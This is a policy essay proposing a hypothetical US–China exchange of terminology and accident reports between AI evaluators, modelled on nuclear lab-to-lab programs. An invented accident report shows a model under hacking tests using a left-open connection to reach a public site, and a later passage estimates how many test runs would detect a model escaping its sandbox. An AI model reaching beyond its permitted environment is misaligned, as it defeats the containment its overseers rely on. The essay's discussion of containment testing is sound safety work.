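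The two governments have promised an incident channel, but as of mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a channel can fail when someone needs it. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat now at the research organisation GovAI, gave an example in a September 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call.

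The two sides also describe the channel differently. Bessent spoke of "serious incidents". The phrase in the Taiwanese report means something like "major emergencies", a higher bar, while Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) has "AI-related incidents". The "best practices" in Bessent's speech became *guifan*, which is closer to "standards" or "norms", in ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). A Chinese reader could take an American's offer to share advice as an offer to agree on rules. These are journalists' words, and the negotiators may have settled on better ones, but the differences show why two evaluators might want a glossary first.

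### Unofficial contact and a small survey

Much of the detailed discussion happens in Track II meetings, where experts talk without representing their governments. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 series of such meetings between China and Western countries, according to Kimmel. One is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought together senior Chinese and Western computer scientists since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Such meetings produce statements and help experts get to know each other, but they rarely involve two groups of testers comparing how their equipment failed.

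Kimmel asked two groups to rate 12 possible subjects for government talks on AI safety. One group was seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was six people involved in the Track II work. They scored each subject from 1 to 5 on the chance that official talks could make real progress on it, and again on its importance in reducing serious risks.

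Both groups thought most of the subjects worthwhile. But the former officials gave only two of them better than even odds: nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an agreement with Beijing, and the use of new AI models to find and close holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly everything. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, four subjects led:

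- the risk that AI models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- controls on models to prevent biological misuse
- dangers from terrorists and others outside governments
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

The views of thirteen people, all Kimmel's contacts or referrals, cannot settle what is feasible. The gap between the groups is still informative, because the pessimists were the ones who had been in official negotiations. They had watched China suspend military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. They had also seen that a 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets online had little effect, partly because it depended on each government's "intent", which neither trusted the other to judge.

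Three of the four leading subjects are awkward starting points for evaluators because the tests themselves may be secret or dangerous. The fourth, accidents during testing, is easier because it mostly concerns cables, permissions and staff fatigue.

### An illustration: permission, partner and review

In a hypothetical exchange, an American government evaluator like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with a team at a state-backed Chinese institute like the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They want to agree on a short glossary and a common form for reporting accidents during model tests. Each will then file one report about an accident of its own.

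The evaluators first get written permission from their governments. The State Department sends the American evaluator a letter that allows two years of work on terminology and accident reports but rules out model weights, test questions and methods of drawing out dangerous abilities. China's responsible ministry gives its institute an equivalent letter. This follows Robert Einhorn's 1994 letter, which set the limits of the US–China lab-to-lab program before any joint project began. Both new letters also include a sentence that the 1994 program lacked, saying that the governments expect the work to be lawful and to benefit both countries.

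They could instead place the work under the Bessent–He talks, which have the presidents' attention. But those talks also cover tariffs, and the two governments have left the tariff cuts and the fate of their trade truce to a summit planned for mid-December. A trade dispute over soybeans could therefore stop a discussion of test accidents. In the example, the evaluators keep their own letters and send the dialogue a short account twice a year.

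Choosing the partner takes longer. The nuclear record supports choosing a partner like CIAE, whose main work was close to the subject of the exchange. So the American evaluator looks for a Chinese team that tests models every week, does no work for the armed forces and can get an answer from its own ministry. The Chinese are worried because the Commerce Department, the evaluator's parent, also restricts chip sales to China. They ask that nobody who works on export controls attend the meetings, and the Americans agree. Everyone attends as a technician rather than a government representative, which is roughly what Yang Fujia meant by "no mixing".

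Before either side shares a draft, a security officer, a government lawyer and an engineer from the company that made the model read it. They sort its contents as the Americans and Russians did in the warhead exchange, into what anyone may see, what only the partner may see and what must not be shared. Like the Soviet specialists who asked for the filter on the cable in 1988, the engineer can remove a detail without explaining to the other side why it matters. For instance, he might round the length of a test run to the nearest day because the exact figure would help a competitor estimate how fast the model works.

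The lawyer must also consider export controls. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Beijing has proposed controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. The United States is also tightening its controls on chips and computing. The evaluators therefore exchange only text, not software.

### Two accident reports

The glossary has about 30 terms and takes four months, mainly because of two words. As in the nuclear talks, *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so the evaluators write "accident" and "deliberate attack" wherever they can. They also disagree about "accident". The Americans want it to include near misses, but the Chinese fear that long lists of them would make their institute look careless. They agree to count any event outside the written test plan that affected, or could easily have affected,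 a person or system outside the test.

Then each files a report.

| Box on the form | American report (invented) | Chinese report (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of test | Hacking tasks inside a sealed network | Whether a model refuses dangerous chemistry questions |
| What went wrong | A technician left one outgoing connection open, and the model used it to reach a public software site | A script copied the model's unfiltered answers to a server that 60 employees could read |
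| Time until someone noticed | 3 hours | 9 days |
| How they noticed | Routine check of network traffic | An employee opened the folder by chance |
| Known harm outside the test | None | None |
| What changed | Equipment blocks all outgoing traffic unless two people approve an exception | The script deletes answers after scoring |
| Withheld | Model, company, tasks | Model, company, questions, answers |

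Neither report contains a score or shows how to make a model more capable, but each gives the other side something to check right away. The Americans might discover that their own answers to chemistry questions are stored on a shared server, and the Chinese might find an open connection. Each partner files its report within 90 days and only after repairing the fault, so that no report describes a weakness that still exists. Anything urgent goes to the governments' incident channel instead. The officials who handle that channel would at least inherit a tested vocabulary, which the users of the crisis telephone seem to have lacked.

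The weak point is that an evaluator could report a trivial accident and withhold a serious one without the other side knowing. The Americans had the same problem with written assurances about closed buildings in Russia. A form that can't be checked is worth trying only because it requires so little, and because the reader loses little if a report turns out to be worthless.

### A joint demonstration, a record and a way to stop

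After a year, each partner builds the same sealed test environment from a published list of ordinary parts and runs an old, freely available model inside it, so that both can check the work. The nuclear precedent is the 1998 demonstration at CIAE, where each side supplied the pieces that revealed least. The partners also test each other's set-ups, as Russian and American institutes tested each other's monitoring systems in the warhead exchange. Each team plants a few faults in a copy of the other's set-up and sees how long the owners take to find them. The model is small enough to run on ordinary computers, so nobody needs a licence for restricted chips or has to rent them abroad, a practice Washington curtailed in November 2026.

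Pooling the results has a use that is easy to calculate. Suppose a model would get out of such an environment once in 50 runs. The chance that one team sees no escape in 60 runs is

0.98^60 ≈ 0.30

so there is a 30 per cent chance that the team wrongly concludes its box is sound. With the other team's 60 runs added, the chance of seeing nothing falls to 0.98^120, or about 9 per cent. This works only if the two environments really are the same, and building them from a common list is a way of finding out whether they are.

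The partners keep one record in both languages, containing every document exchanged and the name and other posts of everyone who attended a meeting. Each recipient adds a line on what it did with each report. Nobody audited the nuclear exchange program with China as the GAO audited the one with Russia, so in the example each side shows the record to an auditor at home every year.

Finally, they agree how to pause or end the exchange. Either evaluator, or the government that authorised it, can pause the work for 90 days with a one-line notice and no explanation. During a pause, meetings and new reports stop, but the glossary stays public and each side keeps a named contact. When the 90 days end, the parties resume, extend the pause once or close the exchange with a statement whose wording they agreed at the start. The US–China lab-to-lab program had no procedure for deciding when to resume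 after the Chinese agencies postponed work in February 1999.

### The example under four shocks

Suppose that in the eighth month American newspapers report that a chip engineer, who has never met anyone from either evaluator, has passed secrets to China. In 1999 a similar allegation, about a leak that predated the nuclear laboratory exchange, was enough to end that program. Here the partners use their agreed pause, cancel one trip and keep reading each other's documents. They lose little because they meet only twice a year.

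A case from November 2026 gives some reason to hope that such an exchange could survive a political scandal. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, resigned after confirming a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent whom the US government was investigating over possible chip smuggling. Nvidia has since reinstated him. Trump and Xi still met three days after Washington tightened its chip rules, and Bessent said the affair did not come up. An American–Chinese working group on dangerous encounters at sea also met in Shanghai that week, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Both contacts had powerful backers, though, and an exchange between two evaluators over a glossary might not. The comparison will also be weaker if the scandal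 turns out to have delayed the AI talks planned for 27 November.

Next, the Americans ask how many test runs the Chinese institute had carried out before its accident, so that they can compare accident rates. The institute declines, because the number would show how much testing it does and perhaps for whom. China turned down the study of mining blasts in the 1990s for a similar reason, since harmless data would have helped outsiders interpret secret data. The form has a box for such cases, where the partner writes only "company secret", "state secret" or "not our job", and the rest of the report stands.

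An evaluator can leave out the number of runs, but a report that omits what went wrong and what the evaluator changed would be useless, so the partners require both sides to fill in at least those two boxes. An evaluator that leaves them empty twice in a row has in effect left the exchange, and the other can end it without accusing its partner of lying.

A hostile inquiry in Congress would be harder to survive. A House committee might demand every document and accuse the American evaluator of training a rival. The evaluator could hand over the whole record within a day, showing who attended, what the reviewers removed and what the Americans learned. Di Capua also had good answers to the Cox Report, but he published them after the damage was done. The record lists participants' other posts because *Containment Breach*, the House report of 2025, emphasized that a Stanford professor also worked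 for a CAEP subsidiary.

Such a record will make the reports blander if the Chinese ministry knows from the outset that Congress may read everything, because its reviewers will clear only what they would not mind seeing in an American newspaper. A good archive also cannot make anybody in Congress want to defend the program. So in the example, the evaluator briefs the chairmen and senior opposition members of the relevant committees before the first meeting and asks for one sponsor from each party. If it finds none, it would be wiser not to start the exchange, since the Chinese may withdraw as soon as the hearings begin, as they did from an arms control meeting in 1999.

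The fourth shock comes when a new official in Washington wants to resume the exchange after a pause. He writes a friendly letter but doesn't mention that the United States benefited in the past, because his colleagues believe that only China gained. General Qian Shaojun refused to restart the nuclear laboratory exchange because of a letter with the same omission. In this case, the Chinese director can point to the sentence about this benefit in the original letters and to the lines in which American testers recorded what they had changed. The new official can then attach the old text instead of writing his own praise.

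He might still refuse, and a later government could disown what an earlier one signed. But someone would have to do that openly and justify it, whereas Linton Brooks's colleagues only had to withhold their approval. The military AI agreement that the presidents reached in Shenzhen has less protection than the hypothetical exchange, because its terms rest on what Bessent told a television channel.

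### Whether to start

Several former American officials see what Washington would learn as the main benefit. They told the South China Morning Post that talks on AI safety offer insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). An accident report, unlike satellite images, would show an American reader how a Chinese institute isolates a model and how long the institute takes to notice a fault.

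Kimmel argues more broadly that some dangers threaten both countries, and that officials should begin with easy exchanges of information in a small working group, then try technical cooperation if that goes well. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, wants the dialogue to go further and cover what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging accident reports would be a modest start towards that, because evaluators would be better able to tell companies how to test if they could explain how their own tests fail.

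Some people want to put off any shared work with China until America is further ahead in AI. They reason as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, did in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down safely. Amodei was writing about the speed of development and does not oppose cooperation with China. Zilan Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington held a similar view, and wanted stricter export controls and measures against copying American models before they would feel comfortable slowing down.

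Zilan Qian asked those people how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. This seriously weakens the argument, because a condition nobody can state can postpone an exchange forever. The argument also depends on what the evaluators would share. A lead of some months is a good reason to withhold a hard hacking test, which a developer could use for training, but a poor reason to withhold news that a technician left a connection open.

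A better argument for waiting is that the institutions are not ready. China has no evaluator with clear authority, the American one depends on companies' goodwill, and the incident channel has no published rules. A first attempt that failed in public could make the next one harder. But evaluators need little authority to write a glossary, and writing it could produce some of the missing rules.

Opponents object to the contact itself. A science-funding bill from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, might well have covered work with a state-backed Chinese evaluator. His committee believes China learns from working alongside Americans even when no document is secret. The nuclear record gives this some support, since Hecker says CAEP learned American methods from scientists who had returned from the West. A Chinese institute could learn how to run a better testing laboratory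 from exchanges between AI evaluators. Whether that is a loss depends on how the institute uses the skill. Better testing could keep a dangerous Chinese model off the market, but it could also make the Chinese army more willing to rely on a model it had tested.

Other critics, whom Kimmel describes without naming, expect Beijing to give up little while it uses the talks to look responsible and delay binding rules. They add that both governments can sign a text about "safety" or "controllability" and mean different things, and that China has been slow to honour earlier promises on hacking and trade. Kimmel accepts much of this but thinks it does not rule out cooperation on dangers both countries face.

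The delay argument now has less force in Washington because Trump does not want binding international rules either. The worry about empty participation is stronger, and the hypothetical exchange could only limit the damage. Its two-year letters expire unless both governments renew them, so the exchange would end by default if the Chinese institute had reported only trivial incidents, such as blown fuses and lost passwords. By then, the Americans would have spent a few people's time and gained a bilingual list of 30 terms.
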